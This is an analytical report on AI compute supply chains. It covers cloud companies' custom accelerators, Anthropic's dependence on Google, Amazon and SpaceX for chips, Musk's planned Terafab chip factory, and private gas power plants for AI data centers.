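Trainium3SR is in limited preview. Its successor, Trainium4, should arrive in the second half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) reports that Amazon expects it to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3. Amazon's Annapurna does the core design in-house, although heise online reports that Broadcom is involved to some extent in the accelerators of all the large cloud companies.

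Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but it is still increasing its purchases of Nvidia GPUs. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, says it has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add 2 million more within two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). If each new GPU is at least as powerful as a GB200, these additions alone will provide about as much computing power as Google's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

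### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Microsoft announced its latest chip, an inference accelerator called Maia 200, in January 2026. The company claims three times Trainium3's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic, the least precise kind that AI models commonly use. That speed matters less because Microsoft makes far fewer accelerators than Google or Amazon, which is why Epoch AI leaves Maia out of its ownership data. Microsoft is probably Nvidia's largest customer, accounting for about 21 percent of its data center revenue. Nvidia could therefore hurt Microsoft more than Google or Amazon by refusing to supply it, but it would also lose the most revenue.

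Meta is in a similar position with its own accelerator, MTIA, which it made in fairly small numbers in 2025. Its other accelerators are about 80 percent Nvidia and 20 percent AMD, measured by computing power. Meta also has a six-year, $10 billion cloud contract with Google, a competitor, and Patel and colleagues identified Meta as a large TPU customer in November 2025.

### Anthropic's planned chip

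Anthropic's chip program is at the earliest stage. In August, Martindale (2026) reported in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* that the company was working with a partner on an inference chip, which Samsung would reportedly manufacture.

OpenAI's program will have taken about three and a half years from its first hires to volume production. At that pace, a program that started in August 2026 would reach volume production around the end of 2029. Anthropic may have started earlier, and better AI design tools could shorten the work, but its chip is unlikely to change the company's position much before 2028. Until then, Anthropic has to use accelerators that other companies designed.

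### How much computing runs on in-house chips

Epoch AI has the best public estimates of what each company owns, measured in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that could perform the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs provided almost 4 million of Google's 5 million. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* finds that every other large cloud company relies mainly on Nvidia.

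| Company, end of 2025 | Its own chips | Nvidia's chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 75% | About 25% | Very few |
| Amazon | Roughly 40% | Roughly 60% | Very few |
| Microsoft | Too few to count | Most | Some AMD |
| Meta | Too few to count | About 80% | About 20% AMD |
| Anthropic (rented) | None | Part of the remainder | About half Trainium2, plus TPUs |

The Amazon row is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's other figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates a Trainium2 at about two-thirds of an H100, so 1.4 million of them equal about 0.9 million H100s. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Amazon accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, which would give Amazon the equivalent of about 1.2 million. The calculation omits Amazon's other custom chips, so the in-house share could be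 somewhat higher.

These figures also cast doubt on Garman's claim that Amazon has the largest Nvidia fleet, because they put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales at more than twice Amazon's. Garman may have been counting individual GPUs, including old ones, or Amazon may have bought an unusually large number in 2026.

Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, so Epoch AI estimates it. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips were sold from chipmakers' revenue and average prices. It then divides Nvidia's sales among customers using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each customer's capital spending. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. For Google, this gives 90 percent intervals of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents for TPUs and about 0.9 to 1.6 million for Nvidia GPUs. Even at the low end for TPUs and the high end for Nvidia GPUs, TPUs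 provide about two-thirds of Google's computing.

The unit of measurement leaves out memory and software, which can matter more than arithmetic during inference. The estimates also count chips that a company owns but hasn't installed yet. Epoch AI thinks only about 69 percent of Google's fleet was running at the end of 2025.

A cloud company's Nvidia share also reflects its customers' needs more than its own. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents GPUs to companies whose software is written for them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, probably depends on Nvidia much less than the 25 percent suggests, since it trains Gemini on TPUs. If Nvidia stopped selling to Google, the cloud business would lose customers, but Gemini's development would continue. OpenAI, by contrast, relied almost entirely on Nvidia chips at the end of 2025.

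### What an alternative does to Nvidia's prices

A developer may be able to pay Nvidia less just because it could buy other chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its whole Nvidia fleet by November 2025, before it had deployed any TPUs.

Their cost estimates explain why the threat would be credible. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, costs Google about 44 percent less to own and run than a GB200. Google adds a margin when it rents out the chip, but a large customer might still pay 30 percent less than for a GB200. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10 percent lower, so the customer's cost per calculation would be about 22 percent lower (0.70 divided by 0.90 is 0.78). A developer that can use both chips has no reason to pay Nvidia more per calculation than it would pay for TPUs, unless it values Nvidia's software or can't get enough TPUs.

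The 30 percent saving is much less certain. Nvidia didn't give OpenAI a lower price. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia chose to invest in its customers instead of cutting prices, which would have reduced its gross margin and alarmed its shareholders, and they treat the investment as a discount. But Nvidia receives shares in return. If the shares are worth what Nvidia pays, OpenAI has bought its GPUs at full price and sold shares to help fund the purchase. The investment is a discount only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares, or provides money OpenAI couldn't have raised on similar terms elsewhere. Nvidia also had other reasons to invest, such as helping a large customer to keep growing.

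Nvidia's gross margin was still about 75 percent in late 2026. That fits the theory that Nvidia competes through investments, but it also fits the possibility that TPUs had given customers no bargaining power at all.

Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis finding that the largest cloud companies pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia's servers than smaller companies that rent out GPUs. The large companies include Oracle, which has no custom accelerator to use as leverage, so the discount may reflect only the size of their orders. An alternative chip probably improves a developer's terms, but the 30 percent estimate looks too high.

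Nvidia can also make the alternatives harder to use. It has invested in CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and other companies that rent out GPUs. Patel and colleagues report that these companies have a strong incentive to keep TPUs and AMD's GPUs out of their data centers, because they want early access to Nvidia's newest systems. Google therefore turned to Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, and to former cryptocurrency miners for extra data center space. Nvidia also offers NVLink Fusion, its technology for connecting chips, to companies that design their own accelerators. A developer that uses it can replace Nvidia's GPUs and still depend on Nvidia for the links between chips.

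### Google and Amazon as suppliers to Anthropic

Google and Amazon developed their chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Anthropic has used those chips for the same purpose, but this makes it dependent on companies that compete with it. Google, for example, wants Gemini to beat Claude, whereas Nvidia mainly wants to sell hardware.

Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They might also use what they learn about Anthropic's business from its orders to compete with it.

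Anthropic's largest contracts are with these three companies and SpaceX, which owns xAI:

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Size of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to 1 million TPUs, then about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027 | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity over ten years | At least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion |
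| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs through 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |

Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes the first three amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the supplier delivers. Patel and colleagues reported that under the contract for the first million TPUs, Broadcom would sell 400,000 directly to Anthropic for about $10 billion, and Google would rent out the other 600,000 for about $42 billion.

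Anthropic's demand has grown quickly since then. Broadcom told investors that Anthropic will need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). Broadcom has also become a creditor and may provide up to $42 billion in financing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX looks the least secure. InterCapital reports that the original agreement, from May 2026, was worth $1.25 billion a month and let either side leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could cancel and use the GPUs for its own models. Anthropic has since signed further deals with SpaceX, which may have different terms.

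### What a withdrawal would cost each side

Amazon could do the most immediate damage to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about 52 percent of the power capacity of Anthropic's computers at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 35 to 70 percent. The share has probably fallen since, because Anthropic has added TPUs and SpaceX's GPUs.

Even so, Anthropic could probably keep serving its customers, and a withdrawal would probably hurt its next models far more than its current ones. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to running Claude for customers. If Anthropic lost half its computers and used a third of the original fleet for customers, only a sixth of that fleet would remain for research and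 training, down from two-thirds. That would be a cut of three-quarters. This estimate combines figures from different dates and assumes that Anthropic could quickly move its customers' requests to other chips.

Amazon would lose a lot by doing this. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's capacity, Anthropic was using around 58 percent of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. No other outside customer uses nearly as many, and Amazon would have to find new users for hundreds of thousands of chips while most of its cloud customers still prefer Nvidia. It would also give up at least $110 billion in committed payments, minus whatever Anthropic had already paid.

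Google could do without Anthropic as a customer more easily than Amazon could. Google says it must double its capacity for serving AI models every six months, so Gemini, Search and YouTube could probably soon use the TPUs that Anthropic gave up, though Google's revenue would fall. This gives Google more leverage over Anthropic than Amazon has, even though Amazon supplied more of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

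Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic, however, give both suppliers a reason not to harm it. Patel and colleagues report that Google agreed to own at most 15 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights, and Rijo reports that Amazon's limit is 12 percent. At the $965 billion valuation that InterCapital gives for Anthropic, each percentage point is worth almost $10 billion. A supplier that crippled Anthropic would destroy much of the value of its own shares and lose its portion of the revenue from selling Claude through its cloud.

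For these reasons, a complete cutoff seems unlikely. More plausibly, Google or Amazon would deliver late or keep the newest chips for itself during a shortage. Either move would slow a rival without ending a profitable relationship, and Anthropic would have trouble proving it was deliberate. Google can also apply subtler pressure by making $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

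Anthropic would have more protection if it owned its chips, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that the company owns very little of the hardware it uses. Google also has some control over TPUs outside its own data centers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan for outside investors to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, in which case Google couldn't simply switch them off. However, Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google hadn't released the source code of the TPU's compiler, which translates AI software into instructions for the chip. Without Google's updates, Anthropic's engineers would have to maintain the software themselves. They could probably do this for existing chips, since some of them used to write compilers at Google.

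### Do three kinds of chip protect Anthropic?

Using TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs protects Anthropic from a decision by any one of the companies that design them. This depends on software that can move work between the chips. Anthropic says its system for this took years of investment, and Forlini reports that it also covers AMD's GPUs. Few other developers could switch between chips as easily.

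The system can't create spare capacity. If Google withdrew, Anthropic could run the same work on Trainium only by taking chips from something else, because Amazon doesn't keep gigawatts of accelerators in reserve. Using several kinds of chips also protects Anthropic less than their number implies, because all four suppliers in the table develop their own AI models. Anthropic's Nvidia GPUs also come largely from rivals.

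The three kinds of chip have nearly the same suppliers. TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Amazon is among the main users of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, so Trainium depends on TSMC for packaging and probably for wafers too. All three use HBM from the same three memory makers. If TSMC stopped shipping, Anthropic would lose its supply of all three at about the same time. Adding AMD's GPUs wouldn't help because they also depend on TSMC.

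A variety of chips is still worth having because it gives some protection against smaller problems, which are much more common than a complete stoppage at TSMC. Google's newest TPUs use TSMC's 2-nanometer process, while Nvidia's Blackwell uses an older one, so a fault in one production line might delay one kind of chip and not the other. A design error in Trainium4 wouldn't affect TPUs.

If Samsung does manufacture Anthropic's own chip, Anthropic would have its first supply of chips that could continue without TSMC. Anthropic might then depend on Samsung for both the processor and the HBM, although it could also buy HBM from SK Hynix or Micron. Samsung, like TSMC, has to buy its EUV machines from ASML.

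## Terafab: SpaceX and Tesla's plan to own a chip factory

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI rely on foundries to manufacture their chips, but Elon Musk wants his companies to make their own. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI a month earlier. Musk wants a single campus to make processors and memory, package them together and test them. He aims to produce enough chips each year to draw one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power.

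Fortune (2026) reports that Terafab would make two kinds of chip. One is for inference in Tesla's cars, robotaxis and Optimus humanoid robots. The other is a high-power chip for computers in space, which SpaceX and xAI would use. Musk expects xAI to take the vast majority of the output.

Tesla already designs the chips in its cars, and Samsung and TSMC make them. xAI depends on Nvidia. On an earnings call in August, SpaceX (2026) told investors that it would build its AI computing "exclusively on NVIDIA" and expected to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. Its first AI satellites, which it wants to start launching in 2027, will also carry a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. SpaceX and Tesla presented their plans for the main Terafab site two days after that call. SpaceX doesn't expect the factory to end its reliance on Nvidia soon. In its prospectus, quoted by Tom's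 Hardware, it predicts that it will keep buying "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from other companies.

### What exists so far, and what it costs

Terafab has two sites in Texas. The smaller is a research factory at Tesla's campus in Austin, where construction began in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*. Musk wants to start commissioning the factory's equipment in the first half of 2027 and to have a working test chip around May or June. The test chip will contain static memory circuits, which manufacturers commonly use to refine a new process, according to Cherney (2026) in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. A working test chip would show that the factory can make a chip, but an accelerator is much harder to make.

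Volume production would take place on land SpaceX owns in Grimes County. The companies plan more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space there and at least 3,000 jobs. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) reported that by late September, builders had poured concrete foundations at one of the Texas sites.

Published costs for Terafab range from $5 billion to $119 billion, mainly because they cover different amounts of construction:

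| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $20 billion | March | A single factory near Austin |
| About $25 billion | April | The project as the press described it when Intel joined |
| $55 billion | May | The initial phases in Grimes County |
| $119 billion | May | Every phase in Grimes County |
| $5 billion | June | What SpaceX agreed with the county to invest by the end of 2030 |
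| $16.8 billion | August | The first stage in Grimes County |

Most of these come from *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, which compared the project's county, state and federal filings. *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, from Tom's Hardware, explains what the August figure covers. The "initial phases" in the county's notice probably include more than the first stage, so the August figure doesn't mean that SpaceX cut its plans from $55 billion. SpaceX's tax filings support this reading. In them, the company forecasts about $18 billion of taxable property on the site by 2030, close to the August figure, and three more phases peaking in the 2030s.

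Only the $5 billion commitment is in a signed agreement, and SpaceX would meet it by investing $4.5 billion. The company can also leave at any time with 30 days' notice. It would then have to repay up to three years of tax breaks, but these are worth almost nothing until it has built taxable property. Grimes County therefore has little leverage over the project in its early years.

### How much is a terawatt of chips?

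Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of how many AI chips the world makes now. At the rate of its October quarter, Nvidia would sell about $430 billion of data center equipment a year. A gigawatt runs nearly 10,000 racks, which would cost about $35 billion if each sells for $3.5 million, so Nvidia's annual sales would come to about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia's chips provided roughly two-thirds of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which suggests a world output of nearly 20 gigawatts a year.

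One terawatt is more than 50 times that. If racks sell for only $2.5 million, it is still almost 40 times. One year's chips would draw about twice as much electricity as the United States uses on average, which helps explain why Musk wants to put so many of them in orbit, where they could run on solar power.

The factory's production target doesn't seem to reach a terawatt either. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that 700,000 of the million monthly wafers would be for memory, which could rival Samsung's entire estimated capacity for DRAM, the type of memory in HBM. That would leave 300,000 a month for processors, or 3.6 million a year. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies as large as the one in OpenAI's Jalapeño, so Terafab could make at most 216 million of them a year, if every die worked. Each Jalapeño draws about 1.25 kilowatts,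 including its share of the host computers' power. At that rate, a year's output would draw at most 270 gigawatts. To reach a terawatt, each chip would have to draw nearly four times as much power.

However, Terafab could fall far short of its goal and still be important, because two percent of a terawatt would equal everything the world's AI chipmakers produce today.

### The case for building it

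Musk mainly argues that existing suppliers won't make enough chips. On the August call he said memory was the limiting factor, with output growing about 20 percent a year and demand growing 200 percent or more. SpaceX needs far more chips for its planned computing in orbit than it can buy now, and it warns in its prospectus that without Terafab it "may not have other sources of sufficient AI chips".

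Chipmakers have reason to expand cautiously, because a fall in demand would leave their factories empty. SpaceX and Tesla would take on that risk themselves and could build for their own needs. SpaceX can also afford to start, since it had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

The companies also expect to shorten the production cycle by making, packaging and testing logic and memory chips in one place. The benefit could be large for an American factory, because TSMC's Arizona dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging in mid-2026.

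How much Terafab would add to the world's chip supply depends on what is limiting that supply. If chipmakers are being cautious about expanding, a new owner with its own demand would add chips that nobody else would have made. If they can't get enough manufacturing equipment, Terafab would mostly take machines that TSMC, Samsung or a memory maker would have used, so xAI would get more chips and its competitors would get fewer. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the project is courting Japanese and Korean suppliers of equipment and materials, and that suppliers and analysts question whether the schedule or the demand will hold.

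### Two years to volume production

In October Musk set a target of volume production by the third quarter of 2028, with "big error bars". He then said only that production in the third or fourth quarter was "at least in the set of possible outcomes". On Tesla's call the next day, he described the target as mass production of some kind of useful chip, according to 东方财富网's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026). That chip could be much simpler than a leading accelerator.

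Recent factories have taken longer than the two years that this would allow:

| Factory | Start | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first in Arizona | Construction, April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3.5 years |
| Rapidus, in Japan | Construction, September 2023 | Planned for 2027 | About 4 years |
| TSMC's newest 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan | Announcement, October 2026 | Planned for the first half of 2028 | Under 2 years |
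| Terafab in Grimes County | Announcement, August 2026 | Target of the third quarter of 2028 | About 2 years |

Rapidus is the closest comparison because it is also a new company trying to start at the leading edge. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that Rapidus had a working EUV machine and a prototype 2-nanometer transistor by July 2026 but no customer committed to large orders. Terafab, by contrast, has plenty of demand from its owners but no production experience. To meet Musk's date, it would have to build almost as fast as TSMC does in Taiwan, where TSMC has experienced staff and a working process.

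SpaceX's tax filings also suggest a slower start. They forecast $176 million of taxable property in Grimes County in 2027, $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion in 2029. $4.2 billion would equip only a small part of a leading-edge factory, though taxable value can differ from spending and SpaceX may have sped up its plans since filing. Terafab could plausibly make some chips in late 2028, but it seems unlikely to supply much of xAI's computing before 2030.

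### Would Intel be the real manufacturer?

Intel joined the project in April 2026, but Cherney found in October that the companies still hadn't revealed how the collaboration would work. The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk’s Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026) describes Terafab as the major customer that Intel's foundry business had been looking for, which implies that Intel would make the chips. By July, Shilov's *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups* (2026) discussed Terafab licensing 14A, Intel's next manufacturing process. Under a license, Terafab's own staff would run the process instead.

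Some observers expect Intel to be the real manufacturer, because neither SpaceX nor Tesla has ever run a leading-edge chip factory. Intel has a manufacturing process, engineers who can run it and long relationships with the toolmakers. The newsletter techsoda, in *Terafab Partnership*, takes Intel's arrival as a sign that Musk had realized chipmaking was harder than he imagined. Capefearadvisors argues that Terafab needs Intel because TSMC and Samsung don't share their processes. On this view, Terafab would be an expansion of Intel, with Musk's companies paying for it and taking the chips.

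Musk disagrees. In October he mentioned talks with TSMC about possible cooperation, but later said that Terafab was committed to running the factory itself. Tesla has also hired Gary Jiang, who managed tool installation for Intel's current 18A process, as a director of Terafab, though a factory needs thousands of trained people. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) noted in November that Musk might reconsider control of the project.

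Intel would have more lasting leverage if it ran the factory than if it only licensed the process. As the operator, it could stop production at any time, much as TSMC can stop making Jalapeños. As a licensor, it would have the most leverage before the factory opened, because once Terafab's engineers had the process working, they could continue without Intel's help. They would still fall behind unless they could develop the next generation themselves.

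Intel can leave Terafab for now, since "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project", according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Electrek, 2026). SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and will negotiate timelines and spending later. SpaceX alone owns TeraFab AI, the company that applied for the state's tax breaks. If Intel left, Terafab would need another source for its manufacturing process, and Musk might not get the control he wants if TSMC took part.

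Intel's progress is another risk, because a delay to its 14A process would delay Terafab even if SpaceX finished the building quickly. In spring 2026, *Intel Joins Elon Musk’s Fab Project*, by marklapedus, reported that 14A was still in development and cited an analyst's estimate that about 65 percent of the chips made on 18A worked.

### What a finished factory would still buy

Even if everything went to plan, Terafab would depend on many outside companies:

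| Input | Main suppliers | Terafab's position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | No alternative |
| Other production and inspection tools | Applied Materials, KLA and others | Alternatives for some tools |
| Packaging equipment | Hanmi Semiconductor, reportedly | Some alternatives |
| Process for making processors | Intel | No other willing licensor known |
| Process for making memory | None announced | Probably needs a license |
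| Repairs, spare parts and service engineers | The toolmakers | Hard to replace for complex machines |
| Wafers, gases and chemicals | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, Linde, Air Liquide and others | Several suppliers for most of them |

Memory may be the largest gap. Terafab plans to use more than two-thirds of its wafers for memory, but Intel's 14A is a process for making processors. A Taiwanese analyst quoted by techsoda expects Terafab to need a license from a South Korean company. Samsung and SK Hynix would have little reason to agree unless Musk offered them a lot in return, because they would be helping a customer become a competitor in a very profitable market.

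The project has begun to buy equipment. *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab* (Li, 2026) reports an order for advanced packaging tools from Hanmi, a South Korean company. It's less clear whether SpaceX has ordered any EUV machines. When an analyst asked about this in October, Musk thanked ASML and the other suppliers for "accelerating equipment deliveries" but didn't answer directly. Chipmakers usually order these machines years before they need them, so SpaceX should already have placed its orders if it wants to produce chips in 2028.

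A working Terafab would protect xAI from TSMC's decisions about which customers get scarce wafers. But SpaceX would have to deal directly with suppliers that TSMC now handles for it, and would have less influence over them than TSMC has. ASML, for example, depends on TSMC's orders, but if it lost Terafab as a customer, it could sell the same machines to TSMC.

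## How private gas plants power AI data centers

AI companies have got much further with private power than with private chip factories. Cleanview, a company that tracks American energy projects, counted 4.9 gigawatts of behind-the-meter gas plants running at data centers in autumn 2026 and 15.8 gigawatts under construction, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). In 2024, xAI's Memphis site was one of the few data centers with such plants.

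Few AI companies produce their own electricity. Energy companies and data center developers build and run most of the private gas plants that power AI data centers. The AI company usually buys the electricity, or only the computing it powers.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A utility that wants a large gas plant usually orders heavy-duty turbines of about 400 megawatts each. In a combined-cycle plant, the hot exhaust from these turbines boils water to drive a steam turbine, so the plant converts more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. Few data centers can get these machines soon enough. Turbine makers have sold so many that the first free delivery slots are after 2030, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a SemiAnalysis study (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). After delivery, a large combined-cycle plant takes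 about two more years to build.

Data centers therefore mostly use smaller machines, which arrive sooner but generally burn more fuel for the same electricity:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time to full power | Cost per kilowatt, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 megawatts | 5 to 10 minutes | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Industrial turbine | 5 to 50 megawatts | About 20 minutes | $1,500 to $1,800 |
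| Piston engine | 0.5 to 20 megawatts | Seconds to 10 minutes | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 megawatts | Not disclosed | $3,000 to $4,000 |

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to turn a generator. Industrial turbines work the same way, but they are designed for use on the ground, run cooler and cost less to service. Piston engines resemble very large car engines. Fuel cells generate electricity from gas without burning it. Oxygen passes through a ceramic layer as charged particles and combines with hydrogen from the gas, producing electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Fuel cells emit very little of the air pollution that makes permits hard to get, but they wear out after five or six years.

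Simple-cycle turbines, which have no steam stage, make up about 46 percent of the planned mix at off-grid data centers, and piston engines make up about 34 percent, according to Cleanview data reported in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026). Engines are gaining because utilities rarely want them, so AI companies face less competition.

The number of suppliers has grown quickly. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. But a few of them still supply most of the capacity. In Cleanview's mid-2026 report, *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas found that five manufacturers supplied 94 percent of the equipment identified from permits and installations, and that Caterpillar and GE Vernova supplied 65 percent. A data center that lost one supplier could probably find another, but it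 might have a long wait.

### Spare units

The American grid has averaged 99.93 percent availability, or about six hours without power a year. An isolated plant needs spare units to match that. Pandey and colleagues describe a data center that needs 200 megawatts, including cooling. With 11-megawatt engines, it would install 26 and run 23 of them at about 80 percent of full power. If one failed, the other 22 would only have to work slightly harder, and three more would be available for maintenance or as a reserve. With 30-megawatt turbines, it would install nine and run seven. The engine plant would have 43 percent more capacity than the data center needs, and the turbine plant would have 35 percent more.

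Backup capacity is expensive when a plant uses large turbines. A 400-megawatt data center that ran on a single heavy-duty turbine would need a second one as backup, which would double the size of the plant.

A plant made up of small units needs proportionally fewer spare units, but every unit needs maintenance. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a plant with 500 engines needs about 40 minor services a week. Caterpillar's schedule also calls for each engine's first large overhaul after 20,000 hours, which is about two and a half years of nearly constant use. The plant's owner therefore continues to depend on mechanics and spare parts, often from the engine manufacturer.

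### Batteries for the swings

During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls faster than a generator can follow. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, power use jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Swings like these can wear out the shaft that connects a turbine to its generator. They can also push a turbine below about half power, where its low-emission burners stop working properly and pollution rises.

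xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries, which respond within milliseconds and let the turbines run steadily. Other plants now plan for batteries from the start. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, has said that batteries average half of the gas capacity across its data center clients. Meta's planned plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, has even more: 350 megawatts of gas generation and 339 megawatts of batteries, which could run at full output for two hours.

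Off-grid plants also have to replace the inertia and fault current that the grid normally provides. The grid has inertia because its heavy spinning machines slow down only gradually when demand jumps, which keeps the frequency stable. Fault current is the surge during a short circuit that triggers a breaker to open. Engines and turbines can briefly deliver five to ten times their normal current, but batteries and fuel cells deliver at most about twice theirs. A site that relied only on batteries and fuel cells might be unable to shut off its own short circuits. Some operators therefore add synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that supply inertia and fault current without generating power.

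Large fuel cell plants are riskier than their simple installation suggests. Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, plans 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that it would need about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors, which store energy for very short bursts. The largest earlier installation had 58 megawatts.

### Why 1.4 gigawatts of computers need 2.3 gigawatts of engines

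OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is designed for 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity. Holbrook and colleagues report that it will use more than 500 Jenbacher gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. The original plan was for 2.3 gigawatts of engines (about 540), 64 percent more than the IT capacity.

Most of the extra generating capacity is for cooling. According to Pandey and colleagues, data centers in Texas typically provide for 1.4 to 1.5 times their IT capacity to keep the computers cool at peak demand. For this campus, that is 2.0 to 2.1 gigawatts. The remaining 0.2 to 0.3 gigawatts is spare capacity, so the campus could keep running with roughly 50 to 80 engines broken or under repair at the hottest time of the year. In cooler weather, it could run with even more engines out of service.

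The finished plant may be larger. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that VoltaGrid, which will supply the power, received a permit on November 19 for 620 engines totaling 2,582 megawatts. If VoltaGrid installs them all, the margin for spares rises from 10–17 percent to 23–32 percent. That is still less than in the 200-megawatt example, which is plausible because each engine is a small part of the plant.

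The campus was probably not running yet in late November. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start "imminently", but two months later Thomas still described it as under construction. VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered only 210 engines and 709 megawatts, enough for around 400 megawatts of computers. Part of the campus may have started without an announcement, but most of it had no permitted power supply until November 19.

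### Who owns the plants

xAI has gone furthest towards owning its power supply, with a plant for its own use in Southaven, Mississippi. The other developers rely on partners:

| Campus | Gas capacity | Who builds or runs the plant | The AI company's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.36 gigawatts running, about 1.2 planned | Crusoe, the data center developer | OpenAI uses the computing |
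| Stargate Frontier, Texas | 2.58 gigawatts | VoltaGrid | OpenAI buys computing from Oracle |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 gigawatts | Bloom Energy supplies the fuel cells | OpenAI buys computing from Oracle |
| Pecos, Texas | 2.7 gigawatts | Chevron is the partner; ownership unclear | Microsoft has signed for the capacity |
| Monarch, West Virginia | 2 gigawatts | American Intelligence & Power ordered the engines | Microsoft has signed for 1.35 gigawatts, with Nscale |
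| Goodnight, Texas | 0.93 gigawatts | Crusoe | Google is the campus's customer |
| GW Ranch, Texas | 7.65 gigawatts | Pacifico Energy developed the project | Amazon owns the site and plans to buy the power |
| Flagship campus, Texas | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not announced | Anthropic is the customer, with Google's backing |

OpenAI has an especially indirect relationship with the companies that generate its power. At Stargate Frontier, Vantage Data Centers is constructing the buildings, VoltaGrid will run the engines, and Oracle agreed to the power deal with VoltaGrid. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing. Its spending commitments to Oracle for this campus and Project Jupiter exceed $150 billion, which gives it a lot of influence as a customer. But it doesn't seem to have a direct contract for the electricity, so it would probably have to complain to Oracle if VoltaGrid failed to deliver.

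Microsoft signed for more than 5 gigawatts of behind-the-meter capacity in roughly the first eight months of 2026. About half came from its agreement with Chevron. Most of the rest came with data centers that Microsoft leases from companies such as Crusoe, which deliver the building and its power plant together.

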